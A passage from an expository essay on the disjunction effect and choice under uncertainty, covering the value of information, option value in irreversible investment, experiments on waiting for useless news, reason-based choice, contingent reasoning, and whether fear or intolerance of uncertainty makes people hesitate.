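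The disjunction law is more revealing here than it was for the gamble. The 1992 rate is 18 points below its floor and Busemeyer's is nine points below, so some players must have broken the sure-thing principle. Random slips can't explain that if people slip equally often whatever they know, because somebody who defects with the same probability *p* in all three conditions has a floor of 2*p* − 1, which is never higher than *p*. Hristova and Grinberg's rate is also below its floor, but only by two points.

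Li and Taplin's row is an average over seven experiments, and the effect varied among them. Shan (2022), in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, lists seven experiments that are almost certainly theirs, since the rates average to exactly the same figures. The unknown rate was below both known rates in four of them, equal to the lower known rate in one, and between the two known rates in the other two.

Xin and colleagues recruited 91 students and excluded 19 for answering suspiciously fast or uniformly. The remaining 72 each played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition, and earned about $5. They believed that each round paired them with a new anonymous opponent on the local network, but no opponents existed. The payoffs varied between rounds but always formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. The rate in the unknown condition was about six percentage points below the lower of the two known rates, and with so many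 rounds per person this difference was highly significant.

The effect was largest among students who cared moderately about other people's payoffs and smaller among the most selfish and the most generous, although those two groups had only 12 students each. The researchers had measured how much students cared at least a week earlier, by asking each one how she would divide money between herself and a stranger.

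## When is it worth waiting to find out?

In the holiday problem, most people who didn't know their exam result paid to postpone the decision. Postponing can be a mistake, but it can also be the best choice, even for someone who doesn't mind uncertainty. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what she could do with the news.

### What news is worth

Suppose an investor can start a project that costs 100, and she can't get the money back afterwards. The project will prove to be worth 160 or 60, with equal chances, and she will learn which in a year. She cares only about her average profit. If she invests now, that is

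0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 10.

If she waits, she will invest only if the project turns out to be worth 160. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit next year is worth 1/1.05 of the same profit today, so waiting gives her

0.5 × (160 − 100) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 28.6.

Waiting is nearly three times as good as investing now, although investing now is also profitable on average. Waiting lets the investor avoid the bad project, on which she would have lost 40.

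If the lower payoff is 110 instead of 60, investing now yields 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 110 − 100 = 35, and waiting yields (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 33.3. She would invest whatever she learned, so waiting only costs her a little money. Savage's businessman is in the same position, because he would buy the property whoever won the election.

Economists call the benefit of learning before choosing the value of information. It is the average result for someone who learns first, minus the average result for someone who has to choose without knowing:

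value of information = average of (best result under each outcome) − best of (average result for each option).

Leaving the delay aside, the value of learning the answer today is 30 − 10 = 20 for the first project, which is the most the investor should pay for it. For the second project, the value is 35 − 35 = 0. It can't be negative for a lone decision-maker like her, because she can always ignore what she learns.

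By waiting a year, she gets the information but loses 30 − 28.6 = 1.4 to the delay, which leaves her 18.6 better off than if she invested now. Waiting would still be better even if there were a 60% chance that a rival would take the project in the meantime, because it would yield 0.4 × 28.6 ≈ 11.4, compared with 10 from investing now.

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't undo the development. Environmental economists often call option value "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

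Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later set out a similar theory for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. Being able to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something she can still act on. Neither theory assumes that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

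*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now yields $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386. But if the factory cost less than about $642, building now would be better, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

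Pindyck stresses that waiting has this value only if the investment is irreversible and the investor can still make it later. Someone who has to build now or never should build, since $300 is better than nothing. The students in the two-step gamble had no later chance either, so option value can't justify their refusals.

When the value of a project changes continuously, the best policy is to wait until that value exceeds the cost by a certain margin, which can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A manager who turns down a project worth one and a half times its cost may therefore be right, even if the decision looks timid.

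### Do people wait too long or too little?

If people generally dislike acting under uncertainty, we would expect them to wait too long in situations like these. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested how well people time an irreversible investment. An earlier version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), describes the experiment in detail. Sixty-nine students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played 80 rounds for money. In each round they saw the cost of a project and a line showing its value, which started at the cost and moved up or down by a fixed percentage about five times a second. A player who clicked to invest earned the value at that moment minus the cost. At every step there was a small chance that the opportunity would vanish, and a player who hadn't clicked by then earned nothing.

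The best policy is to invest as soon as the value reaches (1 + *w*) × cost, where *w* is the premium for waiting:

*w* = 1 ÷ (*B* − 1), with *B* = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²].

Here α is the average growth rate of the value, σ measures how much it fluctuates, and ρ is the rate at which future money loses its worth. In the experiment, ρ came from the risk that the opportunity would vanish instead of from interest. Larger fluctuations raise the premium because there is more to gain from waiting, while a higher risk of losing the opportunity lowers it. For the group with the lowest premium, α was about 0.134, σ² about 0.080 and ρ about 2.34 per minute. That makes *B* about 6.56 and *w* about 0.18, so a player facing a cost of 100 should invest when the value reaches 118.

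The researchers explained the odds to the players, though they could not be expected to work out the formula. Each player stayed in one of four groups, and the table shows the average premium each group held out for.

| Group | Best premium | All 80 rounds | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 32% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
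| High | 80% | 61% | 48% | 80% |

These averages account for the 56% of rounds in which the opportunity vanished before the player invested. Many of those players were holding out for more, so counting only the rounds in which players invested would have made people look more impatient than they were.

In three of the four groups, players invested too early, whereas a general reluctance to act would predict investing too late. With practice they learned to wait longer. They tended to raise their target after investing too soon and lower it after losing an opportunity. By the end, the high group's average had reached the best premium, but its players had drifted far apart and individual errors were large.

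List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, used a simpler choice. A contract cost 10 units and immediately paid back 3. It later paid either a high or a low amount, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a bingo cage. Players could buy the contract before the draw or give up the 3 units and decide afterwards. With *H* for the high amount and *L* for the low amount,

buying now: 3 + 0.5*H* + 0.5*L* − 10

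waiting: 0.5 × (*H* − 10)

difference: 3 − 0.5 × (10 − *L*).

*H* cancels out, so a player who wants the highest average should buy now if the low amount is above 4, whatever the high amount is. Economists call this the bad news principle. Waiting protects the player only from the bad outcome, since she would buy in the good one anyway. In the project that cost 100, interest makes the good outcome matter a little, because delaying a bigger profit costs more. But the good outcome would have to rise from 160 to above 940 before investing at once was better.

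List and Haigh gave these choices to students and to professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. The table shows the share of students who bought before the draw.

| Low amount | Better on average | High amount 12 | High amount 16 | High amount 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| 5 | Buy now | 67% | 52% | 69% |
| 7 | Buy now | 83% | 91% | 89% |

Most students made the better choice in every case, and they responded much more to the low amount than to the high one. When the low amount was 5, between a third and a half waited, although buying was slightly better. Mild caution about money could explain this without any dislike of acting, because waiting let students avoid a possible loss of 2 units and still use the news. The mistake also cost them very little, since a unit was worth one cent to students.

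The traders were worse at waiting than the students. When the low amount was 1 and the high amount was 16, 42% of traders bought before the draw, compared with 21% of students. When the high amount was 20, the figures were 31% and 19%. The traders' units were worth four cents each, so they too had little reason to think hard.

In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), participants chose between options of uncertain value, either at once or after gathering more information. They gathered too much when information was costly and too little when it was cheap, and lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned.

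Some people do hold on too long. In a laboratory experiment, Strack and Viefers (2021, *Too Proud to Stop*) found that many participants were reluctant to stop at a payoff below the best one they had already passed up, and kept gambling in the hope of getting back to it. But this is a reluctance to accept a disappointing payoff after a fall, whereas someone who simply disliked acting under uncertainty would behave the same way before and after a peak.

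People don't consistently wait too long for useful news, but there is stronger evidence that they wait too long for useless news.

### Waiting for news that shouldn't matter

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, distinguish relevant information from instrumental information. If you are going fishing whether or not it rains, the forecast is relevant because you will enjoy a dry day more, but it isn't instrumental because it won't change your decision.

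In one experiment, students imagined choosing whether to register for an interesting course that wouldn't run again before they graduated. Everyone registered when an excellent professor was teaching it. In another group, told that a less popular professor would replace the excellent one, 82% registered, so who taught the course should have mattered to at most 18% of students. When students didn't know which professor would teach but could find out the next day, 56% waited. At least 38% of this group therefore seem to have waited for news that would not have changed their choice if they had known it from the start.

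The researchers then told the students who had waited that the less popular professor would be teaching, and nearly half of them dropped the course. In total, 29% of the group that began without knowing didn't register, compared with 18% of the group that knew all along. Bastardi and Shafir argue that people treat news as important once they have waited for it. A student who waits and then hears that the less popular professor is teaching seems to have a reason not to take the course.

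In a mortgage problem, participants played a loan officer considering an applicant with an unpaid $5,000 debt. Only 29% approved the loan when they knew the size of the debt from the start. In other versions, they could wait to find out which of two amounts the applicant owed, and everyone who waited learned that it was $5,000.

| What the debt might have been instead | Approved after waiting |
|---|---|
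| $25,000, three months overdue | 72% |
| $25,000, one week overdue | 51% |
| $1,000, three months overdue | 29% |

The applicant was the same each time, but the $5,000 debt was good news compared with the larger debt and bad news compared with the smaller one. The contrast between the two amounts could explain some of this, because people who knew the debt from the start had read about only one amount. But it can't explain the course problem, where every version mentioned both professors.

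People who had waited to rule out the $25,000 debt were more willing to lend, so waiting didn't make them more passive here. In another study of Shafir's, which Princeton University describes on its website, 65% of dialysis nurses were willing to give a relative a kidney after first choosing to have a compatibility test, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were suitable.

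Another problem compared waiting for news with waiting for some other reason. Students considered buying a CD player in a week-long sale after their amplifier had broken. If they knew that the repair would cost $90, 91% bought the player. If they wouldn't know until the next day whether the warranty covered the repair, 69% waited, and most of them decided not to buy once they learned that they had to pay for it. In a second version, students who waited did so because the shops had already closed. About as many waited (70%) and they received the same bad news, but almost three quarters of them still bought the player.

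People seem to have waited because waiting was free and the repair bill looked relevant, and only later decided how much it mattered. If they had already worked out that the bill would decide the purchase, they would have dropped the purchase in the closed-shops version too.

Bastardi and Shafir also removed the option of waiting. When students had to decide without knowing whether they owed $90 on a bill, 74% bought the CD player, compared with 91% of those who knew they owed it. Anyone who would buy with the bill would presumably also buy without it, so this looks like a true disjunction effect in a choice between buying and not buying. It is some of the better evidence for a reluctance to act, although most of the students still bought.

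These decisions were hypothetical, but two further experiments used real stakes. In one, a raffle for a cassette player, the winner had to pay $10 or $30, depending on whether the dean's office funded the research. Of the students who knew that the price was $30, 57% entered. Of those who could enter at once or wait to learn the price, only 23% had entered by the end, though they too found that it was $30. However, there were only 45 students in all, and only about seven waited, five of whom then declined, so the evidence about waiting comes from a handful of people. More than half of the students who were not told the price at first declined immediately, which fits a reluctance to commit to an unknown price better than a wish to learn it.

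The other experiment was an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or vetoes the split. If they veto it, both get nothing. Everyone received an offer of $2. Of the players who saw the offer straight away, 20% vetoed it. The others knew only that the offer would be $2 or $5, and 43% of them chose to see it before giving up their veto. Most of those who waited then vetoed the offer, which brought the share of vetoes in the whole group to 35%. This time waiting cost people real money. It also led to the more drastic response, since a veto destroys the whole $10.

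### Is it the missing information that makes people wait?

People who postpone a decision while something is unknown may have wanted to postpone it anyway. Bastardi and Shafir's comparison groups couldn't show this, because people who knew the facts had to choose at once. *Weighing waiting* (Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that in 2003 the psychologist Orit Tykocinski and the economist Bradley Ruffle let people wait even when they already knew the less attractive fact. Many waited, sometimes as many as when the fact was unknown. Tykocinski and Ruffle concluded that people wait to become more confident in a choice they already lean towards.

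Duncan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a penalty for waiting. In the course problem, there were either six places left or only one. In the CD problem, the shop would hold the player for a fee of $5 or $25. Each of the eight groups had 40 students, and the table shows how many postponed the decision.

| Problem and penalty | Bad news already known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Course, six places left | 32% | 48% |
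| Course, one place left | 21% | 0% |
| CD player, $5 fee | 43% | 35% |
| CD player, $25 fee | 27% | 3% |

If missing information makes people wait, the right-hand column should be higher throughout. It is higher only for the course with six places left, and that difference isn't statistically significant. With a heavy penalty, people who didn't know the outcome almost never waited, while a fifth to a quarter of those who knew it did.

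Duncan and colleagues suggest that students found the choice harder when they knew who would teach the course. A student who knows she will get the less popular professor has two options that look about equally good. A student who doesn't know can reason that she will certainly want the course if the excellent professor teaches it, and may want it otherwise, so registering is the safer choice.

The comparison is limited because the known condition always contained the bad news, which made the course and the CD player more attractive when the facts were unknown. This gave people less reason to hesitate and could have hidden some effect of not knowing. With 40 people in a group, the 16-point difference for the course with six places left is also compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 35 points. The researchers didn't measure confidence. The results still count against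 a strong aversion to acting without knowing, because almost everyone did so when waiting had a large downside.

They also fit badly with the holiday problem, where twice as many students paid the $5 fee when they didn't know their exam result. Duncan and colleagues suspect that not knowing the result makes it harder to see what the holiday would be for, whereas a missing price or name leaves only a small gap in an otherwise clear problem.

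### Would any possible answer change the choice?

To decide whether to wait, you can list the possible answers and ask what you would do if you had known each one from the start. If the choice is the same every time, there is no reason to wait. If some answers would change it, waiting makes sense when you would gain more by switching than you would lose by delaying. Waiting can make sense for the investor if the project might be worth 60, but not if the worst case is 110.

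The words "from the start" matter because, given what Bastardi and Shafir found, someone who asks the question only after waiting may honestly answer that the news decides it. But when 34 people saw both versions of the CD problem, only one bought the player in the version with the known bill and then refused it in the uncertain version. More than half still chose to wait, but they no longer let the news change their decision. Waiting was free, so it did them no harm.

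Waiting isn't always a mistake when the news won't change the decision, because people may want the time or the news for another reason. A weather forecast that won't change your plan to go fishing may still change whether you take a coat. A student may want a night to think about a difficult choice, or may find it uncomfortable not to know.

Some people will also wait for news out of curiosity. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) showed 34 people a long series of small lotteries. Participants couldn't influence the results, and they won or lost the money whether or not they looked. In 45% of cases they chose to wait an extra three to six seconds to see the result, and they did so more often when it was more uncertain. Waiting couldn't improve their winnings, but it isn't irrational to spend a few seconds on something interesting.

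Waiting may also improve a decision by making people give the news more weight. Bastardi and Shafir treat the decision people make when they know the facts from the start as their real preference, and 27 of 28 people they asked about an admissions officer who had contradicted himself agreed. But the researchers concede that people sometimes pay too little attention to a fact in front of them. A loan officer who overlooks a debt listed in the file might judge the application better after having to wait for the figure.

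## Do people fail to think through the possible outcomes?

A student who pays $5 to wait for an exam result that won't change her plans seems not to have asked herself what she would do if she passed and if she failed. Tversky and Shafir offered two explanations in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*. One is that she has no clear reason to go to Hawaii until she knows her result, so she may hesitate even if she knows she would go either way. The other is that people are reluctant to think through what each outcome would mean for them, so she hasn't noticed that she would go either way.

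### Choosing by reasons

Shafir and colleagues start from the idea that people facing a hard choice usually look for an argument that would justify one of the options, to themselves or to someone else, rather than calculate what each option is worth. In the two-step gamble, staying ahead after a win and recovering a loss are both arguments for playing again, but a player who doesn't know the result can't rely on either.

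If people need a reason to act, they should also hesitate when their reasons conflict, even if they aren't waiting to learn an outcome. Tversky and Shafir asked three groups of students to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop holding a one-day sale. Each group saw a different offer.

| Players on offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited to learn more |
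|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Sony, reduced to $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa reduced to $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

More people waited when the shop added the good Aiwa, and fewer waited when it added the bad one, which made the Sony look like an obvious bargain. If people simply gave each option a value and took the highest, someone who preferred the Sony to waiting might switch to a better Aiwa, but she would have no reason to start waiting.

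The gap between 46% and 24% is too large to be due to chance. The rise from 34% to 46% is only just distinguishable from chance in groups of about 120. The fall from 34% to 24% could be due to chance, because only 62 students saw the inferior Aiwa.

Waiting after seeing two bargains in one shop can also be sensible, since good deals may be common. Tversky and Shafir addressed this in an experiment on bets, in which students first read a list of all 12 bets they might be offered. Some then had a hard choice between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. Others had an easy choice between a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Either group could pay $1 to add another bet from the list. Averaged over this problem and a similar one about renting a flat, 64% asked for another option when the choice was hard and 40% when it was easy. Because the students had already seen the list of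 bets, they could not learn anything new about it from the two they were offered.

In another experiment, the students had no chance to wait. They had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could swap it for a metal pen that cost a little over $2 in the shops. Three quarters did so. When other students could choose either that pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar value, only 47% gave up the money, although they could see both prizes and there was no unknown outcome. So people may keep what they have because a choice is hard, and uncertainty isn't necessarily the reason when they do.

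The pen and CD player examples don't quite match the holiday problem, though. The arguments about the CD players support different choices, the Sony or the good Aiwa, whereas reward and consolation are both reasons to go to Hawaii. To support the explanation of the disjunction effect, researchers need to show that two different reasons for the same choice are less persuasive than one reason that always applies.

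### One reason or two

In the version of the gamble where the player had already won either $300 or $600, she was sure to stay ahead either way, and not knowing the amount didn't deter people from gambling. Wang, Li and Fang (2011), in *Re-examining reasons leading to violations of Savage's sure-thing principle under uncertainty*, tried the same idea with new stories. They first gave a version of the holiday problem to 60 people in Singapore, whose average rating was 5.18 after a pass, 3.13 after a fail and 4.13 when the result was unknown. The rating for an unknown result was almost exactly midway between the others, so there was no disjunction effect. We can learn little about reasons from this, because these participants didn't feel the same about the holiday after a pass as after a fail.

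Their second experiment used stories about a product promotion and about job performance. In one version, the two possible outcomes gave people different reasons for the same choice, and in the other, a single reason covered both. When there were two reasons, the average answer with the outcome unknown differed significantly from the average of the two known conditions, but when there was one reason, it fell between the answers in those two conditions. *A test of "reason-based" and "reluctance-to-think" accounts of the disjunction effect* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) also found a smaller effect when only one reason was available. The two papers share two researchers, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

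Both teams concluded that the cause is the lack of a definite reason, not a reluctance to think. This doesn't clearly follow, because when one reason covers every outcome, nobody needs to consider the outcomes separately. A player who knows she has won at least $300 can see that she will stay ahead without considering $300 and $600 in turn. Somebody who avoids thinking through the cases would therefore also get the one-reason problems right.

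The average for the two-reason stories also doesn't show how many individuals broke the sure-thing principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens identify the same weakness in group percentages.

### Stating a choice for each outcome

A better way to separate the explanations is to have people decide what they would do after each outcome, then ask what they would do without knowing the outcome. They would still have two different reasons to act, reward and consolation, so they should still hesitate if they need a single definite reason. If they hesitated only because they hadn't thought through the outcomes, they should now stop.

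Tversky and Shafir report that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of their preference under each outcome. This favours the view that people hadn't thought through the outcomes. Shafir and colleagues reconcile this finding with their account by treating the principle itself as a reason, so that a student who notices she would go whatever the outcome gains a new reason to go. That is plausible, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because both predict that people will follow the principle once they notice that it applies.

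Later gamble studies that asked the questions together found a smaller effect, which fits the idea that prompting helps. But prompting can't be the only reason the effect shrank, because the effect was also weak among people who saw just one version.

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky extended the explanation from choice to reasoning, arguing that people often fail to consider each branch of a decision tree. One of their examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, although no letter behind it could break the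 rule. They would avoid the mistake by considering what each possible hidden side of each card would mean.

Shafir applied the idea that people fail to think through possible outcomes to reasoning as well as choice in *Uncertainty and the difficulty of thinking through disjunctions* (1994). The comparison is useful because fear, the main rival explanation of the disjunction effect, can't account for a mistake about cards, but it doesn't prove that the same difficulty stops people from booking holidays.

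### Reasoning case by case

Economists call working out what an action would lead to in each possible case contingent thinking. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments in which people lose money because they fail to do this. It could be difficult both because an uncertain problem has more cases to consider and because the person doesn't know which case is real.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, isolated the effect of uncertainty by turning an uncertain problem into a certain one with the same arithmetic. In the uncertain problem, a buyer makes an offer for a company that is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner. The owner accepts any offer that at least matches this value, and the company is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer.

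| Offer | Profit on a company worth 20 | Profit on a company worth 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | No sale | 10 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −30 |

In the certain version, there were two companies, one of each value, and the buyer made the same offer to both and received the total in the last column. In the uncertain version, there was one company, equally likely to have either value, and the researchers doubled the profit so that the average matched the total. An offer of 20 is better in both versions, unless the buyer enjoys risk enough to accept an average loss.

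The researchers recruited 371 people online. Each played 20 rounds with values like these, then five rounds in which the two values were close together and the higher offer was better. For example, with companies worth 50 and 54, an offer of 54 earns 21 + 27 = 48 in the certain version, while an offer of 50 earns 25. In the certain version, 41.5% of people made the best offer in all of the last ten rounds, compared with 19.7% in the uncertain version. Among other people, who bid for a single company of known value, 62.6% did so.

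Performance fell by 21 points when people had two companies to consider and by another 22 when they didn't know which one they faced, so uncertainty accounts for about half of the difficulty. Risk preferences can't explain this, because in the last five rounds the higher offer is better for anyone who prefers more money. Yet only 48% made that offer every time in the uncertain version, compared with 65% in the certain one.

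The same arithmetic may be harder in the uncertain version because a buyer considering an offer of 120 can imagine buying the good company for a profit of 60 and stop there. In the certain version, she has to consider both companies to work out her profit. The advice that participants wrote for future players fits this explanation. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that 53% of people in the certain version wrote advice covering all four combinations of value and offer, compared with 27% in the uncertain one. In the uncertain version, 52% of those who covered all four had made the best offers, compared with 8% of the rest. This doesn't show whether considering every combination led to the best offers, since people who had already solved the problem could explain it more fully.

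Reading the advice helped far more in the certain version, where 29 of 40 people who read five pieces of it went on to make the best offers, compared with 10 of 41 in the uncertain version. Almost all readers in both groups had seen at least one piece that covered all four combinations, so being shown every case was apparently not enough when people didn't know which case was real.

Esponda and Vespa found much the same with their committee vote. A computer draws a ball from an urn of seven white and three black balls. If the ball is white, two computerised voters both vote white. If it is black, one votes white and the other black. The participant casts the third vote without seeing the ball or the other votes, and earns $5 if the majority names the right colour.

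Most people voted white, the more common colour. They should have voted black, because their vote matters only if the other two voters disagree, and that happens only when the ball is black. In the case-by-case form, the researchers asked people which vote they wanted to cast if the others disagreed. Another 71 people voted in the usual way after receiving a full explanation of when their vote would matter and what they would earn. The researchers did the same with a pair of Ellsberg-style bets, where a mistake is giving two answers that together violate Savage's axiom P2.

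| Problem | Mistakes in the usual form | Mistakes after the explanation | Mistakes in the case-by-case form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 85% | 78% | 46% |
| Ellsberg-style bets | 58% | 44% | 28% |

Esponda and Vespa conclude that people have trouble imagining themselves in a situation that hasn't happened, even when they know that only that situation matters. The voting results support this well, since the explanation removed only seven of the 39 points. For the bets, it removed 14 of the 30. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people it may still reflect a real effect.

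Asking case by case also roughly halved the mistakes in the auction and in one of two problems based on the economist Maurice Allais's paradoxes. In the other, mistakes rose from 19% to 29%, though the rise could be chance. When 131 people answered both forms of the Ellsberg-style bets, 37% were consistent only in the case-by-case form and 13% were consistent only in the other form.

The effect of answering case by case doesn't always last, either. Another 101 people answered the case-by-case forms of all five problems first and the usual forms afterwards. Between 21% and 69% of them, depending on the problem, still changed their answer. This seems to conflict with the 1992 report that people obey the sure-thing principle once they know their preferences. The two findings could both hold if people have to keep those preferences in mind when they face the uncertain question, because here they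 had worked through several other problems in between.

Failing to think through the outcomes doesn't by itself explain why people wait. In the company problem, anyone could avoid buying by offering nothing, yet a quarter of the buyers in the uncertain version were still making some high offers late in the first 20 rounds, even though low offers paid more on average. In Esponda and Vespa's auction, the typical mistake was to bid too much. People who don't think through the cases can act too boldly as easily as too timidly. To explain waiting, we also have to assume that people who can't find an argument for acting will postpone the choice or keep what they have, as the students with the pens did.

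### Can a reason be found for any choice?

In *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, Yukalov and Sornette complain that researchers sometimes explain paradoxes of choice "on an ad hoc basis", which gives the explanations little predictive power. They are writing about decision theory in general, but the criticism also applies to the reason-based account. Whether or not people book the holiday, their choice can be explained afterwards by whether they had a reason to book it. Shafir and colleagues acknowledge that "almost anything can be counted as a 'reason'". They define reasons as whatever affects a decision, whether or not the person is aware of it. Asking people why they chose something therefore can't establish what their reasons were, and people often give explanations that have nothing to do with what influenced them.

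The objection is strongest for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players cooperated most when they didn't know the other's move. Shafir and colleagues suggest that players find the reasons for competing more compelling once the other has moved and the result depends on their own choice alone. But if players had defected more when they didn't know, one could have said with equal confidence that uncertainty gave them a reason to protect themselves. An explanation based on reasons would fit either result, so the result that occurred doesn't test it.

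Elsewhere the account makes predictions that could have failed. It implies that the disjunction effect will disappear when the same reason applies to every outcome, and the effect did disappear in the gamble with winnings of $300 or $600. Fear of an unknown outcome could also explain that result, because nobody in that gamble could finish behind. The experiments with CD players and pens are a stronger test. The account implies that adding an attractive option can make people less likely to choose anything, which is impossible if each person takes the option she values most. Fear of an unknown outcome doesn't predict this for the pens, because the students could see what they would get.

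The account also predicted that the effect would appear again at full strength in the later gamble studies, because the two reasons for playing again were the same as in 1992. It usually didn't. A defender could reply that the online players found these reasons less persuasive than the students had, or that they saw a different reason to play, such as the favourable odds. Either might be true, but neither defends the account if it is proposed only after the result.

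The account also doesn't predict how large the effect should be, or explain why the effect has held up better for the holiday than for the gamble. Researchers could test the account more strictly by having one group of people judge, for a range of stories, whether each outcome gives a reason to act and whether the reasons are the same. They could then use these judgments to predict which stories would produce a disjunction effect before a second group made the choices.

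## Is the reluctance an emotional reaction to not knowing?

In *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, Yukalov and Sornette attribute the reluctance to fear and reject the explanation based on reasons. They argue that uncertainty frightens people and that fear paralyses them, like a rabbit in front of a boa. On this view, the student puts off booking her holiday because not knowing her result makes her too afraid to act.

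### The rabbit and the boa

Their evidence is thin. The boa is an analogy, and the preference for known over unknown risks doesn't imply a reluctance to act. The only other evidence they cite is the 1992 results, which the fear is supposed to explain.

Yukalov and Sornette say that people become more willing to act once somebody explains the possible outcomes in detail, and they interpret the explanation as a kind of therapy that calms people down. But we would expect the same result if people hadn't thought through the outcomes. They also suggest reducing the fear in other ways, such as distraction, food, drink or drugs. Distraction would be a particularly good test, because it should weaken the reluctance if fear causes it, but strengthen it or leave it unchanged if people are failing to think.

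There is better evidence that uncertainty causes physical arousal. Alquist and Baumeister describe an experiment in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* in which people learned over 320 trials which of two pictures of rocks tended to come before an electric shock. Their pupils widened and their skin conductance rose most when the odds were close to even. Both are signs of arousal, which can come from excitement as well as fear.

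The evidence that this feeling stops people from acting is much weaker, and some of it points the other way. Alquist and Baumeister report that women with abnormal smear tests were more likely to follow their doctor's advice if the uncertainty made them nervous. They also report a study in which more aroused people gambled more when the odds were unclear.

Howell and Sweeny (2025), in *Uncertainty*, argue that worry normally motivates people to protect themselves, for example by studying harder for an exam. After the exam there is nothing useful left to do, so the worry just makes people miserable. This explains why waiting for a result is so hard, but not why a worried student would be unable to book a flight.

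### People who say uncertainty paralyses them

If fear of not knowing stops people from acting, those who feel it most should hold back most. Psychologists measure this fear with the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements describe them. Cobos, Quintero and colleagues (2024) used a 27-statement version in *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*. Eleven "prospective" statements concern the wish to know what is coming, and 16 "inhibitory" statements concern whether uncertainty stops a person from acting or functioning. A German version has three parts, covering impaired ability to act, distress and vigilance.

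People who score high on intolerance of uncertainty are more prone to anxiety disorders and depression, but it is less clear how they decide differently. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka, 2025) identifies three definitions of the trait in the literature and illustrates them with a hiker who hears that there is a 5% chance of a storm. She might be unable to bear the thought of getting soaked, however unlikely it is. She might overestimate the chance of a storm. Or she might be bothered by missing information, such as when the storm would arrive, and could either stay at home or look for a better forecast. So the definitions don't all imply that intolerance of uncertainty makes people passive.

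In 2011, Luhmann, Ishida and Hajcak published a well-known test of how people who are intolerant of uncertainty behave. Fifty participants each made 100 choices for small sums. In each round they could take a 50% chance of 4 cents immediately or wait for a 70% chance of 6 cents. The wait varied unpredictably between 5 and 20 seconds. Waiting earned 4.2 cents per round on average, compared with 2 cents for the immediate option. Choosing early didn't shorten the session, because the computer added the unused waiting time to the gap before the next round.

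Luhmann and colleagues predicted that people intolerant of uncertainty would take the worse offer to escape the wait, and found that people with higher scores did wait less often. Someone paralysed by uncertainty should do well at this task, since doing nothing at the first offer leads to the better one. A later study of 56 people found a link only for the inhibitory statements.

Cobos and colleagues then repeated the task with 313 students, after publishing their plan in advance. The sample was large enough to give them a 95% chance of detecting a link so weak that the original study would probably have missed it. They concluded that the link was "virtually negligible". This seriously weakens the idea that people who dislike uncertainty will give something up to avoid an uncertain wait. It doesn't support the idea that uncertainty makes them freeze either, because intolerant people weren't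 noticeably more passive.

Paul and colleagues also found no link between intolerance of uncertainty and how people weighed losses or probabilities. They gave 100 people 120 choices between imaginary painkillers with different side effects. In half of the choices, participants read the chances of each side effect, and in the other half they learned them by sampling. With 100 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link. Participants also chose between two drugs, so the study provides little evidence about people who would rather choose neither.

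Vaccination is closer to the question because people can decline it. Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues (2022), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Attitudes towards Vaccination Impact Vaccinal Decision*, asked 485 French speakers whether they would get vaccinated in six imaginary epidemics. Some descriptions left much more unknown than others, but this had no overall effect on people's decisions. Intolerance of uncertainty did predict how much a person's answers differed between the most and least uncertain epidemics.

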